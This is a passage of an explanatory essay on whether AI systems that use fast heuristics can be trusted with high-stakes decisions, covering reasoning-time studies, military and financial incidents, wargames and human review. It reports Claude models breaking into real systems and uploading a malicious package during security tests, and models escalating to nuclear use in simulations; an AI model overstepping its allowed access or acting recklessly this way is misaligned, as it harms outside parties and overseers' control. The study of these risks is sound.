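Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, tested this signal on decisions that take several steps, such as date arithmetic and counting under conditions. Qwen3.5-27B got 52.3 percent right when it answered immediately and 87.5 percent when it thought first. A smaller model in the same family took about 0.15 seconds to answer directly and typically 30 seconds with thinking. Using labelled examples, Ding and colleagues set a confidence threshold meant to keep errors among the accepted fast answers below 5 percent. On a broader test set, the model could then answer 24.5 percent of decisions immediately, with an error rate of 3.9 percent. The 5 percent limit is guaranteed only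 if new decisions resemble the labelled ones.

Confidence was less useful for deciding where to spend the remaining time. More thinking often did not fix the decisions where the machine was least certain of its fast answer. To estimate the value of more computation, the machine has to predict whether another 30 seconds will correct the fast answer, not just whether that answer is wrong.

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) found another limit in a study of the shooting game Doom. When one right and one wrong answer were drawn at random from a small fast model called Laya, its confidence was higher in the right one 89 percent of the time. When both answers came from the same kind of decision, the figure was 52 percent, close to chance. Laya was confident in fights, which it handled well, and unsure about exits, which it handled badly. Its confidence could therefore be used to identify types of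 situation to hand over to a slower model, but not individual mistakes.

Bailo then let a slower model take over when the fast one was unsure or making no progress. None of the versions reached the exit in 33 games, partly because the game's description did not distinguish locked doors from ordinary closed ones. The slower model mistook ordinary doors for locked ones, and it could not have told them apart by thinking longer.

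Systematic errors are a particular problem for a switch triggered by low confidence. Jev's confidence in its wrong answers to the adapted conjunction problem averaged about 95 percent, so such a switch would have let them all through.

Telling a model to hurry is also unreliable. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted open models partway through mathematics and programming problems. When forced to stop, the models were generally more accurate the further they had got, but some continued reasoning inside the final answer, making it up to ten times longer. When asked only to speed up, some abandoned their reasoning and immediately gave a wrong answer. This behaviour, which Wu and colleagues call panic, caused over 90 percent of the new errors after such requests.

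### Six problems under one budget

Time spent on one decision may not be available for the next. Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens left. It can spend them all on a hard problem that it has a 90 percent chance of solving, or 2,000 on each of three other problems, each with a 70 percent chance. The second choice yields 2.1 right answers on average, compared with 0.9 for the first.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, tested whether models make such choices well. They gave each model sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a shared budget of 20 or 80 percent of what the model normally used on such a set. They had also run each problem alone at several budgets, and used those results to work out which division of the shared budget would have produced the most right answers. They judged each model against that division, so the standard was the model's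 own demonstrated ability.

The hindsight division did better in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. On programming problems without tools, for instance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 1.38 out of six with the tight budget, but would have solved 3.12 with the best division of that budget. With the looser budget it solved 3.06, but could have solved 4.62.

These gaps overstate what better planning could achieve, because no system has advance information about which problems it will solve and how much of the budget each will take. Dividing the budget equally doesn't need this information, and with the looser budget it beat the divisions chosen by at least three of the six models. This comparison also favors equal division, because it counts a problem as solved if any of several solo runs solved it within an equal share of the budget.

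Wang and colleagues shuffled the problems, but without tools every model still did worse on the last problem than on the first, at both budgets. With the tight budget, the first problem took between 20.5 and 52.9 percent of the output, compared with an equal share of 16.7 percent. The models were following a crude rule of using a large share of their output on whatever came first, which predictably led to errors on the last problem.

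A simple scheduling rule helped in some cases. When the models had tools and a tight budget, Wang and colleagues required them to look briefly at every problem before working further on any. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, but the abstract reasoning score of another model, Hy-3, fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Their explanation is that running a program soon shows whether an approach works, while a brief look at an abstract puzzle uses up budget and reveals little. The models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may divide their effort better.

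### Training under a live clock

Developers usually train reasoning models on tasks that pause until the model answers, so the models can't learn the effects of delay. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of the snake game and of Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road, that kept running while the model reasoned. They also gave the model each new position as it reasoned, so that it could revise its decision, and they ran the games slowly at first and gradually sped them up.

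They tested the trained model on a Frogger task that was not in its training, in which the frog must cross the road and return. The table compares it with the same model trained on games that wait for each move, and with one trained to stop reasoning and move before each step ends.

| Training | Won, 400 tokens per step | Won, 50 tokens per step | Failures at 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
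| Games that wait | 49.2% | 0% | 100% too slow |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 97.2% | 24.2% | 75.8% wrong move |
| Live clock that speeds up | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% too slow, 11.7% wrong move |

The model trained on games that paused for each move never made a wrong move in this test. It lost because cars hit the frog while it was still reasoning. The capped model always moved in time but often chose bad moves. Training under the live clock reduced both kinds of failure at high speed, apparently because the model learned to adjust the length of its reasoning to the danger.

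AgileThinker earned an average of only 18 percent of the available reward on the unfamiliar tasks. This suggests that adding a fast partner to a model trained without time limits is not enough when steps are very short. The result doesn't contradict those of Wen and colleagues, who used much larger models and allowed at least 4,000 tokens per step.

Live-clock training is the most direct remedy for poor timing, but the evidence comes from one small model in two simple games. The training also requires slowing the world down at first, which a developer can do in a simulator but not on a road. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained model's reward still fell by 31 percent between the slowest and the fastest clock.

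### Turning slow study into fast rules

Another remedy is to do the reasoning beforehand, when there is no deadline. Pan and colleagues propose a method in which GPT-6.1-sol teaches Jev. The teacher studies recordings of Jev's failed games, tries other moves in paused copies of those games, and writes short instructions. Jev tests the drafts at full speed, and the teacher revises them. The system adopts new instructions only if they raise Jev's score on a separate set of games. Jev plays alone, so the teacher's 19 seconds per response do not delay its moves.

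Two rounds of this raised Jev's average on games held back for the final test from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six types of game, and cost about $24 in computing fees. The practice seems to have been essential. Instructions that the teacher wrote from the recordings alone left the average at 13.1, while a single round with practice by both teacher and student raised it to 19.4. Even after both rounds, Jev scored lower in running games than the 28 it had reached without instructions when the games paused.

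The instructions are heuristics in the strict sense, because they let Jev skip inference that the teacher has already done. For example, one Tetris instruction says that when the stack of pieces is below a height of 17, Jev should favour clearing a line only if that also lowers the highest point and buries at most one more empty square. Jev receives this instruction without the teacher's reasons for the conditions. On a board of a different height, 17 would no longer mark the same level of danger, and Jev would have no stored reasoning it could use to detect this.

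Slow study therefore reduces errors in the cases it covers, so a larger share of the remaining errors falls in the cases it misses. Suppose a fast system is wrong 20 percent of the time in every kind of case. Its teacher studies situations that make up 95 percent of its work and cuts the error rate there to 4 percent. In the other 5 percent, the new rules fit badly and raise the error rate to 50 percent. The overall error rate falls to 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 50 = 6.3 percent, but the unstudied cases' share of the errors rises from 5 percent to about 40 percent. Those errors will also tend to be systematic, since the same rule fails in the same way each time.

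The results show signs of this. The teacher wrote a second set of instructions for Mario based on new failures, but the system rejected it because it lowered Jev's score on the separate games from 32.5 to 22.4. When Pan and colleagues gave the adopted instructions to other models, most scores rose, but StartLux 27B, which had been better than Jev at Tetris, fell from 33.1 to 24.1 in that game. They did not test the instructions in games the teacher had never studied.

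Schneider and colleagues ran a test of that sort on a model they had trained to choose moves without any reasoning, so that all its deliberation had in effect taken place during training. Its average reward was 28 percent lower on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, while models that could still reason during play lost at most about 10 percent. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) reports a related pattern in language models that work through a text before anyone asks about it. The preparation helps most when the question is easy to predict from the text.

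Checking new rules on separate cases, as Pan and colleagues do, catches a bad rule only if those cases include the situations where it fails. The teacher also needs an environment it can pause and reset. For a power grid or an intensive care unit, that environment has to be a simulator, which contains only the emergencies its designers thought to include.

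## What has happened when machines made or shaped fast, high-stakes decisions

Records of actual decisions are a severe test of a fast system because real emergencies include ones that no designer put into a simulator. These records can also mislead, because only a fault in the machine's decision rule is clearly a heuristic error, and a disaster may instead result from the data it used, the time allowed or the people who accepted its output.

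### Missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

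One criterion was the lack of a reply to a radio identification signal. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted signal, but the battery did not have the codes for it loaded. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

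The crew had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The fault therefore lay in all four places, but the rule did contain a heuristic error, because it used a flight path and a missing reply in place of knowing what the object was. Any friendly aircraft with the same fault and a similar descent towards a battery could have been misidentified in the same way. The rule also ran as intended. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures.

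The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reported that Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootings amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 percent of the batteries' 11 engagements. Because friendly aircraft are so much more common than missiles, a rule that misidentifies very few aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of the engagements it triggers.

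The Board also judged that at least eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements succeeded and that the ninth probably did. No enemy missile caused any damage in the areas Patriot was defending. The Board thought the largely automatic way of operating would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

According to a press account collected by the AI Incident Database, the battery reported the F/A-18 to an air-defence headquarters as an Iraqi missile. The headquarters also designated the jet's path as a missile track, so this second opinion did not save the jet. Operators may have been poorly prepared to notice such errors. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes a briefing in which the Army blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic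 missiles, during which some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic had weakened.

People make the same kind of mistake with other equipment. In a third incident in 2003, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the crew of an American cruiser mistook a returning jet for a Houthi cruise missile in December 2024. More human control therefore does not fully solve the problem of poor identification.

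### A selling rule that ignored the price

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official inquiry's account of how it began. A mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target sales of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

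The program used volume as a rough measure of how much the market could absorb. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 900 a minute and needs 83 minutes to finish. If volume rises to 30,000, it sells 2,700 a minute and needs 28 minutes. But volume can also rise because frightened traders are selling, and the program then sells faster as buyers disappear. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, roughly 2,700 a minute.

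Fast trading firms made volume an even less reliable guide. They bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them forcefully about ten minutes later, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash*. The official inquiry found that in one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Most of that volume came from the firms trading with one another.

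This was a systematic error in a decision rule, and anyone who knew the rule could have predicted its direction. The seller had also used a better method before, selling the same number of contracts over more than five hours by combining manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time.

Another automatic rule stopped the fall. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders had dropped to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day, and a safeguard at the exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the price then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The safeguard only had to detect that the next trades might move the price too far, without analysing why prices were falling, and a short pause did little harm if the alarm was false.

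The pause did not cover individual shares and funds, and more than 20,000 trades in them took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Unlike a missile launch, these trades could be reversed, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

Researchers disagree about how much of the crash the program caused. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the market was already falling and had fewer buyers than usual. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were limit orders, which set the lowest price the seller will accept. Those orders took price into account, although price did not slow the program's overall pace. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who usually buy from sellers and resell to buyers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could absorb little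 of a 75,000-contract sale. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the futures market, including on the day of the crash.

### Old data about a school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike on a primary school in the city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the government had not formally released the findings of its investigation. The explanations so far come mostly from unnamed officials.

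Their accounts agree that the data were out of date. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of American reporting, states that the military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

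The main fault lay in the stored data and the links between them, because no rule for choosing targets can work well if the data list a school as a military base. The correct information existed but did not reach the people who needed it, as with the note about smoking in the clozapine patient's records. A shortcut may have made this worse, because relying on an old classification without checking it means assuming that nothing has changed.

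The role of AI is less clear. The US military used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, which is compatible with all three accounts.

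Reports also differ on whether staff were warned about old intelligence. 凤凰网 reports that some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated information, but no alert came. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the military's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different systems.

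Lack of time is a weak excuse in this case, because a school building does not move and the United States chose when to begin its attack. Comparing the target with a recent photograph might have been enough to catch the error. The military had also given up some of its capacity for such checks. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the government ended a programme that had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

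### A false report and a false simulation

Another error during the same war nearly led to a confrontation between nuclear powers. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes a CNN report from September that the US military was preparing to board a Chinese ship because it believed the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake.

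CNN's account does not make clear how the analyst used AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system made a systematic error, invented a detail or worked from bad data. The analyst and the people who acted on the report clearly accepted it too easily. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from. The case is also evidence that people can catch an error before it takes effect, though here they did so very late.

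In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the testers had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

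The testers were responsible for the false instruction and the open connection, but the models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This resembles anchoring on the testers' statement, though four incidents are too few to establish that the mechanism is the same. The models' mistaken belief explains only part of their behaviour, since Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

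### Fast machines with good records

Driverless cars make consequential decisions in fractions of a second, and the best-documented ones crash less than people do. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by its taxis with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 96 percent fewer injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo later reported about 90 percent fewer serious crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

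The company produced these comparisons itself, but the reductions are too large to be explained by modest errors in the estimates for human drivers. The taxis' 127 million miles are too few to show whether they are better or worse than people at avoiding fatal crashes. At the American rate of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to be involved in fewer than two deaths over that distance.

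Good average performance has not prevented systematic errors. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 occasions on which Waymo taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses, some of them after the company had changed its software to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a recall to update the software again. Every taxi used similar software, so the error recurred across the fleet. The buses' cameras recorded it, and the company could work on a correction before any child was hurt.

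Automatic ground-collision avoidance has a still narrower task. The US Air Force began installing it in F-16 fighters in 2014, mainly to save pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up sharply, and returns control to the pilot. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots.

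This is a heuristic, because the system uses one standard escape manoeuvre instead of searching for the best one. Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid the ground. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, which keeps false alarms rare, and the pilot can override it.

The harm a false alarm can do matters more to these successes than the narrowness of the task, since the Patriot's task was narrow too. An unnecessary climb or a five-second trading pause does little damage, while an unnecessary missile can kill a friendly crew. Feedback also matters. Taxis meet junctions and pedestrians millions of times, and engineers can compare each prediction with what happened next. Patriot crews engaged only nine enemy missiles in a whole campaign, so they had very little experience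 of the real task.

Even a safe fallback can fail when many machines need it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. They could treat these junctions as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. A surge in requests slowed the replies, and taxis stood still and blocked traffic. Stopping was safe for a single taxi, but many stopped taxis could delay emergency vehicles.

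### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers study simulated nuclear decisions because nobody can build up a record of real ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced the action a model had chosen with a more severe one.

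In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range and usually a smaller yield than those aimed at cities. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and won none. Telling it that the game would end on a particular turn made it escalate sharply as that turn approached, and it won 75 percent of those games. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought the model was cautious.

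However, this deadline limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking. A known final turn changes which action is best, because an opponent cannot retaliate after the game ends. GPT-5.2 may therefore have escalated because it reasoned carefully about the rules. The result shows that a deadline can make a system more aggressive, but not that hurried thinking was the reason.

The games are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The scenarios and the list of actions came from one researcher, 21 games is a small sample, and the models could probably detect that the crises were simulated. Their training text also included decades of nuclear strategy and fiction. Newer models may behave differently.

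Payne's games also had no human players for comparison. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave more than a hundred national-security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models made broadly similar choices overall but differed in many individual actions. The models' choices also varied with the model used and the researchers' instructions. The overall similarity does not show that the models are safe, because the experts did not face real consequences in the game either.

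### What a human reviewer can catch

The usual safeguard for such decisions is a person who can veto them. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Stanislav Petrov is the model for this role. He was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

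Petrov had information that the warning system did not use. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He later estimated that he had about an even chance of being right. His decision is good evidence that a reviewer can catch a machine's error, but one famous success does not show how often reviewers succeed.

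Experimental results are less encouraging. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss problems it does not flag. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid noticed 97 percent of the important events, while those with an aid noticed only 59 percent of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

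Expertise only partly protects people from a machine's wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms (breast X-rays) and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 45 percent.

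That experiment measured what happens when the machine is wrong, so it does not show whether radiologists should use it. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support detected 29 percent more cancers than ordinary screening and required 44 percent fewer readings. People can therefore do better with a machine than without one, even if they often miss its errors. The risk is greatest when those errors are systematic, because the reviewer then tends to miss the same kind of case every time.

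Review also weakens when recommendations arrive faster than people can check them. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a full check catches 80 percent of errors. Reviewers who check everything will miss 20 errors, but if they only have time to check 200 recommendations chosen at random, they will find about 16 errors and miss about 84. Checking the lowest-confidence recommendations first would still miss confident errors like Jev's.

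Figures from recent wars suggest that this is a practical problem. Checking each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran for a full hour would have kept 42 teams busy for 24 hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the American total at 5,500 targets by 11 March, or more than 450 a day. Planners can check fixed targets long before a war begins, so these numbers do not prove that anyone skipped a check, but they show how much work must be done beforehand for final approval to be quick.

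The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, despite evidence that it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. Its sources said they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check cannot detect that the system has marked the wrong man. The Israeli military disputed the account and described Lavender as a database that analysts use alongside other sources.

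Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 argued that human approval may not amount to control if AI leaves too little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A reviewer also needs evidence beyond what the machine used. Petrov had ground radar and his own understanding of nuclear strategy, whereas the headquarters that checked the F/A-18 repeated the battery's error.

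*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could supply some of that evidence by comparing a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or by detecting unusual readings from a faulty sensor. Such tools might have helped in 1983, but a system trained only on earlier launches and faults could also misread a rare reflection.

After the Minab strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir also changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could catch an outdated record if Maven compares the record with recent images or with notes like the one from 2019, but not if it only rereads the same database, which would still list the site as a military facility.

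## Whether such systems can be trusted to decide alone

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's errors and miss others, so whether the third premise holds depends on how the review is arranged. Where it does hold, the fourth premise implies that the machine should not decide alone. But a person who had to decide in the same few seconds would use rules of thumb too. A machine that errs in one decision out of 20 is a good substitute for a tired officer who errs in one out of ten, even though it is worse than a perfect judge.

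### The people who would decide instead

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, outperformed generalist physicians on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. A Korean news story, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without references got 22 percent right.

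박 relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals normally give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. The emergency cases are probably a fairer comparison, and the gap there was still 33 percentage points.

However, the study did not test rapid decisions. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and debate before settling on an answer. It also weighs the expected value of each test against its price. The results are good evidence for a machine with time to deliberate, but they do not show how it would compare with a physician if both had 30 seconds.

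A gap this large also makes a human veto look less attractive. If a physician who is right 36 percent of the time overruled the system whenever they disagreed, the pair would also be right 36 percent of the time. Review helps only if the reviewer can tell which disagreements come from the machine's errors.

Human judgment is not a reassuring standard for the highest-stakes decisions either. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) warns that mental shortcuts cause particular trouble in crises, when information is incomplete and the gravity of the outcome can itself distort judgment. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments on such distortions with nearly 3,000 Americans. Opponents of nuclear weapons, for example, became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American troop deaths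 rose.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin describe one of these experiments. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end it sooner without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent in the group told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent in the group told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims.

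When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent. Consistent choices could partly explain the fall, since most people willing to strike would presumably choose the less deadly option. The rise is harder to defend, because adding a worse option gives nobody a reason to like the other one more. The participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, so the experiment does not show how a president would choose. Their error was systematic, though, and a simple program could avoid it if its designers made it count every death equally.

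A machine's bias can also be easier to correct than a person's. The factory network, for example, ignores how much each machine produces and always gives odds of 5 to 3 that a defective item came from machine A. An engineer who discovers this can multiply those odds by the production odds. If A makes 1 percent of the items, the result is (5/3) × (1/99) = 5/297, or a probability of about 1.7 percent, which is correct. The engineer can then install the correction in every copy of the network, whereas each doctor or officer has to unlearn a bad habit separately.

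The correction works only if the network makes the same error every time. If the network sometimes already accounts for the production shares, the engineer's formula will count them twice and give A a probability of about 0.017 percent, a hundred times too low.

### Biases that people do not share

In a short online post, *Biased AI heuistics*, the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a machine's biases might be much harder to find than a person's. Critics of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had objected that its thesis treats intelligence as ideal Bayesian reasoning and ignores practical limits. Armstrong considered what would follow if a very capable AI did rely on many heuristics, and found the prospect worrying.

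He argued that people understand idealised agents, and understand human biases fairly well, but that a machine full of unfamiliar heuristics is like neither a human nor an idealised agent. His example is an AI that has too little confidence in its views and changes them too quickly. Testers would probably notice this if it happened everywhere. But if it varied with the subject and the kind of new information, they might be able to do very little to predict or control the AI's behaviour. The engineer's formula would not work for a bias like that either.

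One commenter replied that heuristics are easier to calculate than ideal behaviour, so outsiders should also find them easier to predict. This is true of early chess programs, whose rules a person could read, but it doesn't help outsiders predict a neural network whose shortcuts nobody can write down. However, testers can run a copy of the network on a million cases, which they can't do with a human general.

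A second commenter pointed out that people function well despite their biases, and even correct some of them without being able to inspect their own "source code". The response was that the machine might function very well too. But the people who have to make sure it behaves well have become worse at predicting its decisions. A third commenter asked whether programmers who gave a machine human heuristics would also give it familiar biases. They might, but machine learning can produce heuristics that nobody programmed, and a machine that started with human ones might soon replace them.

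The most telling reply was that heuristics may not be special, since any learning system may be unpredictable until someone runs it. Armstrong's worry does seem to apply to opaque learned systems in general, including those that reason slowly.

Later evidence supports part of his argument. In Kraishan's tests, framing pushed language models' answers the opposite way from people's. Nobody is known to have exploited KataGo's ring error until an attacking program revealed it, though a person could then understand and use it. Non-human biases can therefore be hard to predict even when people can understand them once found, so deliberately searching for them is more useful than trying to deduce them from human psychology.

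### One flaw in a thousand copies

Suppose a thousand machines each make one decision, with a 1 percent chance of error. If the errors are independent, about ten machines will fail, and the chance that more than 25 will fail is less than one in 50,000. If instead the machines all run the same software, face the same situation and share one flaw that the situation has a 1 percent chance of triggering, there is a 99 percent chance that none will fail and a 1 percent chance that all will.

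Both cases average ten failures, so a safety record with only averages would not show the difference. That difference matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures, as with the driverless taxis that stalled in San Francisco. It also matters when engineers rely on one machine to take over from another.

Copies of a machine fail together only if they meet the situation that triggers their shared flaw at the same time. If a thousand copies see a thousand unrelated patients, and each patient has a 1 percent chance of triggering the flaw, the errors will scatter as independent ones do. Power cuts, market panics and wars are more dangerous because they put many machines in the same unusual situation at once. People also share errors, as the Linda problem showed, but nobody can give a thousand people an identical error, as copying a machine does.

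Models from different developers may fail on the same cases, which would limit the benefit of buying machines from several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly known link, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so using better models may not reduce this overlap.

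Agreement on wrong answers was also high in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, but such figures do not show how often two models fail on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both by dividing the number of answer pairs in which the two models make the same error by the number in which at least one model is wrong.

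Suppose two models each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong. They both fail on five questions, and on four of those they give the same wrong answer. That is 80 percent of the questions both get wrong, but only about 27 percent (4 of 15) of the questions at least one gets wrong. A program that compared their answers would flag six of the first model's ten errors. A second model can therefore be a useful check, but there may be nobody else to catch the four errors it misses.

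### Opponents who look for the flaw

Designers may reasonably ignore a flaw that appears in one ordinary case in a million, but an opponent who knows how to create that case can do so repeatedly, as the program that beat KataGo did. Using many copies of a system gives opponents more reason to look for flaws, because whatever defeats one copy defeats the rest. An opponent who obtains a copy can also practise in private, so the designers may not learn of the flaw until the first real attack.

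Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that automation can also remove a safeguard armed forces now have. Soldiers and officers can question an order, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, so a bad order does not automatically spread. If perfectly obedient machines replaced them at every level, a single hack, disloyal insider or misaligned system could take control of a decisive share of the force.

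Torges draws remedies from nuclear command. One is to limit how much of the force any single part of the network can reach, and to avoid a vulnerability that all the parts share. Another is to require more than one party to approve the use of force. Torges expects the first to be easier to introduce because it protects the commander's control, while commanders often resist the second because it restricts them. Torges is mainly concerned with who controls the machines, but limits on reach would contain the damage from a machine's error as well as from a hack.

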